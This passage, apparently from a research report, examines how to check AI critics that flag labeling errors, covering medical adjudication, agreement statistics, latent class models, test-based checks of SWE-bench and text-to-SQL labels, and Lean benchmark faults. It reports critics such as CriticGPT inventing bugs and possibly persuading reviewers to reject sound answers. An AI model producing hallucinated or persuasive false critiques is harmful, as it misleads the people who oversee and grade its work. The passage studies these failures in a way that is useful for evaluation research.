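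The team sent 834 sections to adjudication. The first annotators had disagreed about 402 of them, and GPT-5 alone had found an error in another 389. Most of the remaining 43 came from answers with planted errors that everyone had missed. Two groups then ruled on all 834. The 21 medical experts, paid $130 an hour, relied on what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers, paid $30 an hour, had to look for published evidence. Both groups read the comments that the annotators and GPT-5 had written about each section.

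The medical experts found errors in 692 sections (83 percent) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71 percent). People had raised many of the disputes, so these percentages don't measure how often GPT-5's flags were confirmed. GPT-5 had flagged 592 of the sections. Based on the published agreement counts, the experts upheld about 90 percent of these flags and the fact-checkers about 87 percent.

The experts' agreement with the critic is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also found errors in 71 percent of the 242 sections that GPT-5 had not flagged. The fact-checkers found errors in 48 percent of the same sections. These sections were in the pool because a person had raised a concern or the team had planted an error, so a high rate is not surprising. But a panel that upholds nearly every complaint will make any critic look accurate, and these experts found errors in most of the sections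 they saw.

The wording of the task may have encouraged experts to find errors. Experts who saw no error at first, or who wanted to do more research, were then asked to rule "assuming the comments are correct". The share of judgments that found an error rose from 65 percent in the first round to about 85 percent after this follow-up. Experts had wanted more research in 12 percent of their judgments, and nearly all of those became findings of error. The follow-up rulings show that the comments would describe an error if they were true, but not that they are true.

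The fact-checkers may have upheld fewer claims because they had to base their rulings on evidence they had found, or because clinicians notice problems that published sources don't cover. The two groups' rulings matched 73 percent of the time. When they differed, cases where only the expert saw an error were about twice as common as cases where only the fact-checker did. Without an answer key, we can't tell which group was right more often.

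Cecil and Freedman also tried the procedure on MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical chatbot answers with expert annotations. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had left unmarked, and new medical experts upheld 51 of these flags (78 percent). The new experts also reviewed 59 sections where only the original annotators had marked an error, and agreed with them on 32 (54 percent). GPT-5 did better than the annotators in this comparison, but the new experts had a broader idea of what counts as an error. Some of the flags they upheld concerned trivial points, such as whether doctors use stirrups during amniocentesis. Cecil and Freedman therefore warn against treating the result as an audit of MedExpert by its own standards.

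### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Without an answer key, researchers often report how well the reviewers agreed. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same ruling. It can be high simply because one ruling is very common.

Two medical experts ruled on 114 of the sections in the Cecil and Freedman study. Both found an error in 90 sections, both found none in 2, and they disagreed on 22. Each expert was the only one to find an error in 11 of those 22.

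| | Reviewer B: error | Reviewer B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: error | 90 | 11 | 101 |
| Reviewer A: no error | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 101 | 13 | 114 |

The reviewers agreed on 92 of 114 items, or 81 percent. But each reviewer answered "error" 88.6 percent of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say "error" on 78.5 percent of items and both say "no error" on 1.3 percent, so they would agree 79.8 percent of the time.

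Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.807 − 0.798) / (1 − 0.798) ≈ 0.04

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The paper reports 0.05 on a closely related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.27. If the reviewers had agreed just as often but split their rulings evenly between "error" and "no error", kappa would have been 0.61. The two experts in the Nahum study had lower raw agreement (75.7 percent) but a much higher kappa (0.486) because their rulings were more balanced.

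A kappa near zero doesn't prove that the medical experts were guessing, because the team had deliberately filled the pool with suspicious sections, leaving few clean ones on which the experts could agree that nothing was wrong. If 98 percent of a critic's flags were correct, a few mistakes could give two excellent reviewers a low kappa. Researchers should publish the full two-by-two table so that readers can calculate either measure.

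### Why reviewers can agree and still be wrong

Every measure of agreement counts two reviewers who make the same mistake as agreeing, so a unanimous answer can look reliable and still be wrong. In the crowdsourcing test by Nahum and colleagues, all three workers called about 146 of the 400 texts "consistent". For 37.9 percent of these, both the original label and the final gold label were "inconsistent". The workers had probably overlooked the same details.

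The medical annotators seem to have done the same. They agreed unanimously on 77 percent of the 1,741 sections that more than one of them had judged to contain claims, but they agreed that there was an error in only six. With these unanimous judgments as the answer key, only 2 percent of GPT-5's flags are correct. When Cecil and Freedman added the medical experts' rulings on disputed sections to the key, the figure rose to 90 percent. Even if the experts upheld too many flags, the first annotators must have missed many of the same errors.

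Shared training is one cause of such agreement. PaLM2's answers to four versions of the prompt had a kappa of 0.696 on the disputed items, higher than the experts' 0.486 before discussion. All four sets of answers came from one model with the same training data, so they should agree even when they are wrong. Nahum and colleagues therefore make a weak argument when they take the models' high agreement as evidence that the models' labels are similar in quality to the experts'. People who learned from the same textbook or annotation guide can also share mistakes, though usually not to this extent.

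Shared sources have a similar effect. Two fact-checkers working separately may both open the first search result, find the same outdated recommendation and uphold the same false claim, so their two votes rest on one piece of evidence.

Discussion can make a panel more accurate, but it can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. In the Nahum study, 69.3 percent of the votes that changed during discussion went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". This would be expected if one expert had found a contradiction and shown it to the other, which is a good reason to change a vote. But people also defer to whoever sounds most certain. If the five reviewers in the earlier example always followed their most confident member, who was no more accurate than the rest, they would agree every time but still uphold 10 percent of false claims and 60 percent of true ones, the same as a single reviewer.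 Auditors should keep the votes cast before discussion, because those cast afterward are no longer independent.

### What disagreement alone can reveal

Disagreement does tell us something about accuracy. If four reviewers usually agree and the fifth often differs from them, the fifth is probably less reliable, unless the four share a misconception. Latent class models use such patterns to estimate reviewers' error rates. They treat each label's true status, right or wrong, as a hidden class and search for the rates that best explain the votes.

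The classic method, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, estimates the hidden labels and each reviewer's error rates together, without gold labels. It starts with a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each reviewer's accuracy. It then recalculates the probability that each label is wrong, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The standard model assumes that, once we know whether a label is wrong, knowing one reviewer's vote doesn't help us predict another's.

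Even with this assumption, two reviewers aren't enough. Each flag has four possible results: both reviewers uphold it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The shares of flags with each result must add up to one, so the votes provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the true error share p, and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose reviewers A and B both uphold 340 of 1,000 flags, A alone upholds 160, B alone upholds 160, and neither upholds the remaining 340. Each row of the following table predicts exactly these counts.

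| True error share p | Se of each reviewer | Sp of each reviewer | Flags upheld by exactly two of three such reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.725 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 240 |
| 0.64 | 0.725 | 0.90 | 287 |

The two reviewers' votes fit equally well whether 36 percent or 64 percent of the flagged labels are wrong. Flagging more items wouldn't show which figure is right, because it would only measure the same three numbers more precisely.

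A third reviewer makes the problem solvable, because three reviewers can produce eight combinations of votes, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. The predicted counts now differ across the three cases, as the last column shows. Chance typically shifts these counts by about 13, so 1,000 flags are enough to tell the cases apart. With 100 flags, the predicted counts would be 19, 24 and 29, and chance would typically shift them by about 4, so the answer would often be unclear. The analyst also has to assume that the reviewers do better than chance, because swapping "wrong" and "right" throughout the model explains the votes equally well.

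Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two reviewers can be enough if they judge two groups of items with different error shares. Each group provides three numbers, which gives six numbers for six unknowns: two error shares, two sensitivities and two specificities. An auditor could use a critic's high-confidence and low-confidence flags as the two groups, since the Nahum results suggest that their error shares differ. However, the method requires each reviewer to be equally accurate in both groups, which may well not hold because low-confidence flags probably include more hard cases.

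Correlated errors do more damage. Suppose 500 of 1,000 flagged labels are really wrong, and three reviewers make no random mistakes but share a misconception that leads them to uphold the flags on 100 of the 500 correct labels. All three then uphold the same 600 flags and reject the other 400. A latent class model will estimate that p, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, is 0.6 and that the reviewers are perfect. In fact p is 0.5 and their specificity is 0.8. The model identifies the labels that these reviewers believe are wrong, and the votes can't show which of those beliefs are mistaken.

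With four reviewers, there are 15 independent numbers and only nine unknowns, so the analyst can use the spare numbers to check whether the votes fit the assumption of independence. This check can expose some correlations, such as two reviewers who agree suspiciously often, but not a misconception that all the reviewers share completely, because the votes in the last example fit the independent model perfectly.

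### Tracking a shared bias

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose estimating shared bias as a second hidden quantity, along with whether the label is correct. In their example, a rater wrongly prefers the longer of two answers. Two judges who also favor long answers then approve the label, one after the other. A standard calculation treats the two approvals as independent and so overestimates the probability that the label is right.

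In a simplified version of the model, a judge supports a right label with probability σ(w) and a wrong label with probability σ(−w). The parameter w measures the judge's accuracy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a score into a probability. With w = 1, judges support right labels 73 percent of the time and wrong labels 27 percent of the time. A shared bias toward a wrong label adds d to the score, which changes the probability of support to σ(−w + d). With w = 1 and d = 2, judges support that wrong label 73 percent of the time, as often as they support a right label without the bias.

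Whenever d = 2w, a wrong label with bias behind it gets exactly as much support as a right label without bias, and repeated votes can't tell them apart. Yang and colleagues prove that if d is larger than w, the standard calculation becomes ever more certain that the wrong label is right. When d = 2w, their own calculation instead settles at

b₀(1 − ρ₀) / [b₀(1 − ρ₀) + (1 − b₀)ρ₀]

where b₀ is the initial probability that the label is right and ρ₀ is the initial probability that the bias is active. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the probability that the label is right settles at 0.90. After a thousand more votes from the same kind of judge, it would still be about 0.90.

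To counter bias, JABER can have judges label the item afresh instead of asking them whether the existing label is acceptable. This helps if the size of the bias relative to the judges' accuracy differs between the two tasks. JABER can also refer the item for a final judgment or leave it unresolved. It chooses among these options by comparing their costs with the expected cost of a wrong label.

JABER's gains so far are modest. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the total expected cost by an average of 4.65 percent compared with a version that tracked bias and correctness separately. In one simulation with a high penalty for errors, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5 percent of cases, against 15.2 percent for the standard calculation. When the penalty was low, it accepted more wrong labels than the standard calculation, 26.4 percent against 22.1 percent,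 because further checking wasn't worthwhile. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims, with language models as judges, JABER made no labeling errors and its cost was 2.67 percent lower than that of the separate-tracking version.

JABER's guarantees assume that the user knows how accurate the judges are and how strongly each bias affects them. The obvious source for those numbers is a set of items with known true labels. The user must also list the possible biases in advance. A verbosity bias is easy to list, but a panel is unlikely to list an outdated belief about a drug dose that its members share.

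## Can running code or tests settle the dispute?

If a critic says that a program has a bug, a reviewer can often run the program to check. The result doesn't depend on what the reviewers believe, so it can expose a mistake that a whole panel shares. But this works only if the alleged bug would have an observable effect, and somebody still has to say what the program should do.

### Turning a flag into an experiment

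The Python function was supposed to open files only inside `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code converts the path to its full form and raises an error unless the result starts with the characters `/safedir`. McAleese and colleagues show CriticGPT warning about similarly named folders and about symlinks, which are shortcuts to files stored elsewhere.

Suppose a rater graded this code acceptable. To test the critic's flag, the reviewer first writes down the requirement, preferably in the task's own words. Here, the function must refuse files outside `/safedir`. The reviewer then looks for an input that the code would handle differently depending on whether the grade or the critic is right. A file called `x` in a new folder, `/safedir_other`, is outside `/safedir`, so correct code must refuse it. If the critic is right, the function will open it because its path begins with `/safedir`.

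The reviewer then creates the file, calls the function and compares the result with the requirement. Because `/safedir_other/x` starts with `/safedir`, the function raises no error and opens the file, so the grade was wrong.

Trying a few other paths also helps, because if the function refused everything or opened everything, the reviewer would suspect the setup or a different bug.

| Path | Should the function open it? | Does it? |
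|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/x` | Yes | Yes |
| `/etc/passwd` | No | No |
| `/safedir_other/x` | No | Yes |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | No | No |
| `/safedir/link`, a symlink to `/etc/passwd` | Probably not | Yes |

Running the code can expose an invented bug, as the path containing `..` shows. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so this path starts with the right characters but leads out of `/safedir`. The function simplifies the path to `/etc/passwd` before checking it, and then refuses it. A critic could still plausibly claim that the path gets past the check, and a reviewer who only read the code might agree. The contractors in the CriticGPT experiments could run code, which is a useful safeguard when critics invent bugs as often as these did.

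The symlink gets through, as CriticGPT predicted. This breaks the requirement only if a file linked into `/safedir` still counts as outside it. It probably should for a security check, but the task description doesn't cover links.

The critic's suggested fix needs its own test. CriticGPT recommended Python's `os.path.commonpath` "or a more robust method". Since `commonpath` compares whole folder names, it would stop `/safedir_other/x`. But it doesn't follow symlinks, so the last path in the table would still open. A reviewer who upheld the flag and pasted in `commonpath` would fix only half of what the critic flagged.

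### What a run can and can't prove

A correct program must give the right output for every input it may receive, so one valid counterexample shows that the program is incorrect. Passing tests don't prove that it is correct, because they cover only the inputs somebody tried.

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that should return n separate empty lists. The planted error replaces the correct line with `[[]] * n`, which creates one list and refers to it n times. The faulty function passes a test that asks for three lists and checks that all three are empty. But if the test then puts a 1 into the first list, the 1 appears in all three.

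Testing at random is a slow way to find such faults. If a bug affects a share r of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − r)^n

If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 tests. The reviewer can skip this search if the critic's report includes an input that triggers the bug.

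Naming an input also makes a false claim easy to reject. For example, running the function once shows whether it opens `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. The claim "this function is insecure" names no input, so a run might confirm it but could never rule it out. Running the code can't settle other complaints, such as the objection in one example critique of the list function that the name `n_lists` isn't very descriptive.

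A counterexample counts only if the specification allows the input and determines the expected result, and if the testing environment works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute excludes 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems from its runs because they don't run reliably on its systems. For example, some tests need network access, and some problems need conflicting software versions. Models had already solved at least 11 of the 16 on another setup, so a failure on Epoch's machines would be weak evidence that the code is wrong.

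### Tests are labels too

Tests may have been written for a purpose other than settling labeling disputes. SWE-bench takes its tests from the code changes that originally fixed each problem. The people who wrote them wanted to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for every other valid solution.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the unfair tests. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 problems. Three of them reviewed each problem, and one severe objection was enough to drop it. They flagged 61.1 percent of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions. One such problem came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user had reported that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. To pass, a solution had to issue a warning with the exact wording that the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion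 the solver never saw.

Despite this strict rule, some of the 500 problems in the final benchmark still had bad tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-verified every objection. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems, or 59.4 percent. In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one solution. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

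Even if the remaining 362 problems were all sound, 82 faulty ones would be about 16 percent of the benchmark. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

One of the narrow cases is the problem with the unmentioned function `get_annotation`. A user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to show type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The original fix happened to add `get_annotation` as a helper, and without it Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in the file.

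A reviewer could confirm this flag by writing a fix with a differently named helper, checking the diagrams it produces, and running the tests. If the diagrams are right and the tests still stop at the import, the tests have rejected a correct solution. Running the code shows only that the import failed, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the diagrams meet the request and whether the description requires the helper name that the tests import.

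The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder. The original code change fixed three reported problems with this function, but the benchmark's description mentions only one of them, which is that the function misses the root 0. `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17² both leave no remainder when divided by 17. Models often add the missing root correctly and then fail the tests for the other two problems. Those tests were reasonable checks of the original change and are wrong only as a label for this description.

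A model can pass an unfair test by using information that isn't in the task description, so a pass isn't enough to reject a flag against the test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. The model had probably learned this from material published after the original fix.

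### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro lets us compare reviewers who relied heavily on execution with reviewers who worked mainly from the task materials. Agents investigated the 286 tasks flagged by the automated filter in a copy of the software, where they could run tests, read nearby code and find out why earlier attempts had failed. The engineers started from the problem statement, the tests and the original fix. The researcher who read the agents' summaries upheld 200 flags, and the engineers upheld 249.

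The gap between the two totals suggests that running the tests doesn't settle whether a task is broken. An agent can prove that the tests require something the description doesn't mention, but the task may still be fair if a competent programmer would have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code. OpenAI gave the agents access to that code partly so that they could judge this. The agents may have correctly cleared tasks that the engineers were too quick to call broken, or they may have expected programmers to guess too much. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, so they probably had some doubts even about the 37 tasks they didn't count as broken.

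The reviews also differed on what was wrong with the tasks, most of all on low-coverage tests, which check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. This was the label engineers chose most often on 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1 percent (about 30) in the agents' review. OpenAI considers the agents' review more conservative because the engineers more often found several faults in the same task.

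### Why audits miss lax tests

It is harder to notice when a lax test accepts a wrong solution than when a strict test rejects a correct one, because failures attract attention and a wrongly accepted solution looks like any other success.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 overly strict tasks, 50 overly lax ones and 400 sound ones. A model passes 10 percent of the strict tasks, 96 percent of the lax ones and 80 percent of the sound ones. An auditor who reviews only the model's failures will see 45 strict tasks, 2 lax ones and 80 sound ones. Even if the auditor judges every task correctly, strict tasks will seem more than twenty times as common as lax ones, although the benchmark has equal numbers of both.

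The February audit selected its 138 problems in this way, so it's no surprise that both of its named categories describe tests that reject good work. Its 59.4 percent figure is strong evidence that SWE-bench Verified understates what models can do on hard problems, but little evidence of how often the benchmark gives credit for bad solutions. The SWE-Bench Pro filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, which may be why that audit found more low-coverage tests.

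An auditor can look for lax tests directly by deleting part of the original fix and rerunning the tests. If they still pass, either the deleted part was unnecessary or the tests fail to check it, and someone has to read the description to tell which. The auditor could also inspect solutions that passed, especially short ones.

### Reference queries and the data they run on

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a model receives a question about a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The label is a reference query. The benchmark runs both queries and counts the model's answer as correct if the results match.

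Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, built a critic that checks a reference query by running more queries on the same database. On the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, it took about five steps per example and cost 44 cents. It flagged 274, and experts upheld 228 of those flags, or 83 percent. On Spider 2.0-Snow, they upheld 70 of 79 flags. Experts upheld a flag only if at least one of the critic's stated reasons was valid, so these rates are better evidence about its reasoning than verdicts on the labels alone would be.

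Some of these errors can be confirmed with little interpretation. A question in Spider 2.0-Snow asks about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The database function expects the longitude first, but the reference query gives the latitude first, which moves the search from the Persian Gulf to northern Ukraine. The function's documentation and one run are enough to confirm the flag.

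Other faulty queries give the right answer on the existing data. One question in BIRD asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorts lap times as text, so a time of 11 minutes ranks below one of 2 minutes because the character 1 comes before 2. No lap in the original database exposed the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added a row with a time of 11:00.365. With that row, sorting by text no longer finds the slowest driver. In a sample of 100 BIRD examples, they had to modify the data for six of them so that wrong queries would not pass.

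The added row settles the sorting error but leaves two other faults in the question. It doesn't say whether to return the driver's name or ID number, or which year's French Grand Prix it means. Jin and Zhu rewrote it to ask for the ID and to cover every year, which is a sensible repair but one of several possible.

The database doesn't contain definitions of the words in a question either. Another example asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, and the annotator's note equates this with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. A query can count the extra children but can't show that the K stands for kindergarten, so the reviewers looked that up.

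Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, compared reference queries with queries written by several language models. They calculate that if four models are each right 65 percent of the time and err independently, the chance that all four are wrong and agree is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5 percent. But models can share a misreading as easily as panelists can, and Zhou and colleagues warn that disagreement with the reference doesn't guarantee an error. Agreement doesn't rule out an error either, since a correct query on the original Grand Prix data would have returned the same driver as the faulty reference.

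Every query in BIRD can be executed, yet auditors disagree widely about how many are wrong. Published error rates for different parts of the dataset run from about 7 percent to over 50 percent, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in method and definition. When they checked 200 random queries by hand, they judged 68 to be wrong, including 47 that BIRD's own experts had left unchanged when revising the dataset. Either those experts missed many errors or they defined errors more narrowly.

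### Recomputing a number

A reviewer who repeats a calculation with the same wrong formula will get the same wrong answer. One BIRD question asks how much faster, as a percentage, one speed is than another, and the reference query divides the difference by the faster speed. For speeds of 250 and 200, this gives 20 percent, although 250 is 25 percent faster than 200. Code can calculate either figure, so the reviewer needs to know that "faster than 200" means dividing by 200.

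In several medical examples, BIRD calculates a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. This formula gives an age of 26 on January 1, 2026 for someone born in December 2000, who is really 25. Jin and Zhu count these examples as errors, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which counts completed years. But the query follows the benchmark's own note, which prescribes the subtraction, so it would be more accurate to flag the note than the query.

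A mathematical formula can sometimes be refuted with a single value. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, discuss a problem from a benchmark called ProverBench about integer solutions of

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy

According to the problem, the solutions satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. The left side of the equation is 4 + 25 − 1 = 28, but the right side is 40.

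Substituting y = u + 2x reduces the equation to u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions are given by u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The original claim has u and x the other way around. With them swapped, n = 1 gives u = 2, x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides of the original equation equal 16. The calculation proves that the original claim is false. Swapping the letters is very probably the right repair, although that depends on what the problem's author meant.

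Recomputing a label can't catch errors in the inputs. If GPT-4 extracted a wrong value from a patient's notes for MedCalc-Bench, rerunning the scoring script will reproduce the wrong score.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each proof establishes its statement. An accepted proof is among the most reliable kinds of evidence, but it concerns only the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the kernel can't check whether that statement matches the original English problem.

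Like test suites, benchmarks of formal proofs can give a model too much credit or too little. A formal statement may be easier than the original problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes statements that cover only non-negative numbers when the original problem concerns all real numbers. A model that proves the easier version gets full credit. Other formal statements are impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems with machine-proven defects, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

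A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench was supposed to assume that N is the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no number below N be a period, but its definition always counted 0 as a period. Nothing could satisfy this condition, so a prover could finish the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

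Lean can certify this kind of defect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable proof of the fault. Many of the others were warnings about risky expressions, such as a possible division by zero, whose result Lean defines as zero. Some versions overlap, so the findings aren't a count of distinct errors.

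Mismatches in meaning are harder to find automatically. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 detected 91 percent of the mismatches, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct. A reviewer would have to read about four flags to find one real fault, and probably more in ordinary data, where faults are less common.

The check itself can also fail. Before Lean version 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a proof that the kernel had properly verified. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Reviewers should rerun important proofs on a corrected version of Lean and check which axioms the proofs use.

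Attempted proofs can also flag errors in the statements being proved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, maintained with Google DeepMind, that includes many unsolved problems. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove them, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the formal statements. Contributors have fixed 291 such mistakes so far. Sometimes the error was in the informal problem. Attempts to formalize a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that it needed several extra conditions, and the published wording has since changed.

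Because of this risk, any claimed solution to an open problem in the collection triggers a manual check of the statement. Problem 124, also by Erdős, which an AI system called Aristotle produced a proof for, shows why this is needed. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the formal statement contained an unintended extra assumption, which the proof did not use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the formulation was weaker than Erdős had intended and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The two accounts may describe different departures from the original problem. Rechecking the proof wouldn't show how much of Erdős's question it answers.

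## Should reviewers see the critic's verdict?

OpenAI's audit of "flawless" ChatGPT answers suggests that showing reviewers the critique can greatly raise the confirmation rate. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large subset of the training answers that raters had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6 percent of "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

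The gap could exist because the critic picked out worse-than-average answers, which would get more poor ratings even from people who never saw a critique. The critiques could also have revealed real faults that an unaided reader would miss, or persuaded reviewers to mark down sound answers. The first two explanations would reflect well on the critic, but the third would make some of the confirmations false.

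The wording of the question may also have contributed. Reviewers with a critique judged whether it had found a serious problem, while the second contractors had to find the problem themselves.

### How much selection could explain

Suppose the 6 percent comes from a representative sample of all "flawless" answers. Let f be the flag rate, a the share of flagged answers that reviewers would mark down without seeing a critique, and b the same share for unflagged answers. Then

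f·a + (1 − f)·b = 0.06

If selection explains the whole gap, the critiques changed nobody's ruling, so a must be 0.24. Since b can't be negative, 0.24·f can't exceed 0.06, which gives

f ≤ 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

Selection alone can therefore explain the 24 percent only if the critic flagged at most a quarter of the answers. If it flagged exactly a quarter, b would have to be zero, meaning the critic flagged every answer an unaided reviewer would mark down. A flag rate of 10 percent is easier to believe, because unaided reviewers would then mark down 4 percent of the unflagged answers.

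At higher flag rates, a can be at most 0.06/f. If the critic flagged half of the answers, unaided reviewers would mark down at most 12 percent of those flagged, so at least 12 of the 24 percentage points would need another explanation.

This calculation assumes that both groups of reviewers were equally strict, that "similarly poorly" meant the same drop in rating for both, and that the samples were large enough to limit the effect of chance. It also depends on what the 6 percent covers. If the second contractors rated only answers that the critic had flagged, selection explains none of the gap, because both groups judged the same kind of answer.

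McAleese and colleagues don't report the flag rate or the number of answers in either group, and they call the answers behind the 6 percent only "flawless". They used a version of CriticGPT that they describe as a more conservative critic than ChatGPT, which weakly suggests a low flag rate. But they trained it mostly on code with deliberately inserted bugs, which may have biased it toward finding faults in any answer.

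They also found that reviewers who started with the highest-scoring critiques were more likely to find a problem and saw fewer invented ones. This suggests that the scores helped select good critiques, but the scoring model was trained to predict which critiques people would rate highly, so the top critiques may also have been the most persuasive.

### A two-by-two experiment

An auditor can separate the effect of selection from the effect of the critique by taking random samples of flagged and unflagged answers and randomly deciding which reviewers see a critique. All reviewers answer the same question, such as "How would you rate this answer?", without being told which answers the critic flagged. The critic has no complaint about an unflagged answer, but the auditor can make it write one. McAleese and colleagues used a search method that forces CriticGPT to quote a passage and comment on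 it, which would work here too.

The results might look like this, with invented percentages for the answers that reviewers mark down:

| | Critique hidden | Critique shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 12% | 24% |
| Unflagged answers | 4% | 7% |

With critiques hidden, reviewers mark down 12 percent of flagged answers and 4 percent of unflagged ones, so the critic's choice of which answers to flag accounts for 8 points. Showing the critique raises the rate for flagged answers by another 12 points, to 24 percent. Showing the forced complaints about unflagged answers adds 3 points.

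These invented figures are consistent with the published ones. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, unaided reviewers would mark down 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 percent overall. So even if the flag rate were low enough for selection alone to explain the full 24 percent, the critiques could still be responsible for half of it.

The group without critiques is essential because an apparent effect of the critiques may have another cause. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model transcribe images of tables and revise each transcription seven times, guided by an AI judge's list of errors. On financial tables, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by the same amount when Kim removed the judge's complaints and simply told the model to improve its work, even though the false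 complaints had been concentrated among the tables that got much worse, which made them look like the cause. Kim studied a model revising its own work rather than a person ruling on a flag, but an audit needs the same comparison before it credits or blames the critique.

### Measuring persuasion with false critiques

The two-by-two experiment doesn't show whether the critiques helped reviewers find real faults or led them to see faults that weren't there. Suppose that 24 of 100 flagged answers are bad. Unaided reviewers notice 12 of them, and reviewers who see the critiques notice all 24. Now suppose that only 12 are bad. Unaided reviewers notice all 12, but reviewers who see the critiques also mark down 12 of the 88 sound answers. In both cases the share of flagged answers that reviewers mark as bad rises from 12 to 24 percent, although p, the true error share among the flagged labels, is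 twice as high in the first case.

We can distinguish these cases by showing reviewers false critiques of sound answers. If critiques only reveal real faults, reviewers will reject all the false ones. If critiques persuade as in the second case, reviewers will uphold about 14 percent of the false ones (12 of 88). Other reviewers should judge the same answers without a critique, because people mark down some sound answers anyway, and only the increase over that rate measures persuasion.

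The auditor has to know that the answers are sound, so this works best with items that can be checked thoroughly, such as short programs with extensive tests. Some answers should contain planted errors and be paired with accurate critiques, or reviewers will soon learn to reject every critique.

The false critiques also have to be as convincing as the critic's own mistakes. An easy way to get them is to collect claims by the critic that somebody has already refuted, for instance by running the code. McAleese and colleagues give an example in which CriticGPT reviews a short encryption program. One comment is that the program's library could be confused with an outdated, insecure one, and another is that the program discards a tag needed to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues state in the caption that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but not which. A reviewer who isn't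 a cryptography expert could easily accept both.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers catch only part of what a critic invents. In other experiments, contractors wrote reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete, and they often deleted some. The finished reviews contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than reviews that contractors wrote without help. However, other contractors decided which problems were invented, and they may have made mistakes too.

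### What reviewers see in existing audits

Blind review can hide the critic's verdict, the original label, or whether the critic flagged the item. Audits differ widely in how much they hide from reviewers.

| What the reviewer sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| The item, the original label and the critic's reasons | CriticGPT's flags on "flawless" answers; a physician's spot check of MedCalc-Bench |
| The item and comments from the critic and earlier annotators | Cecil and Freedman's medical experts |
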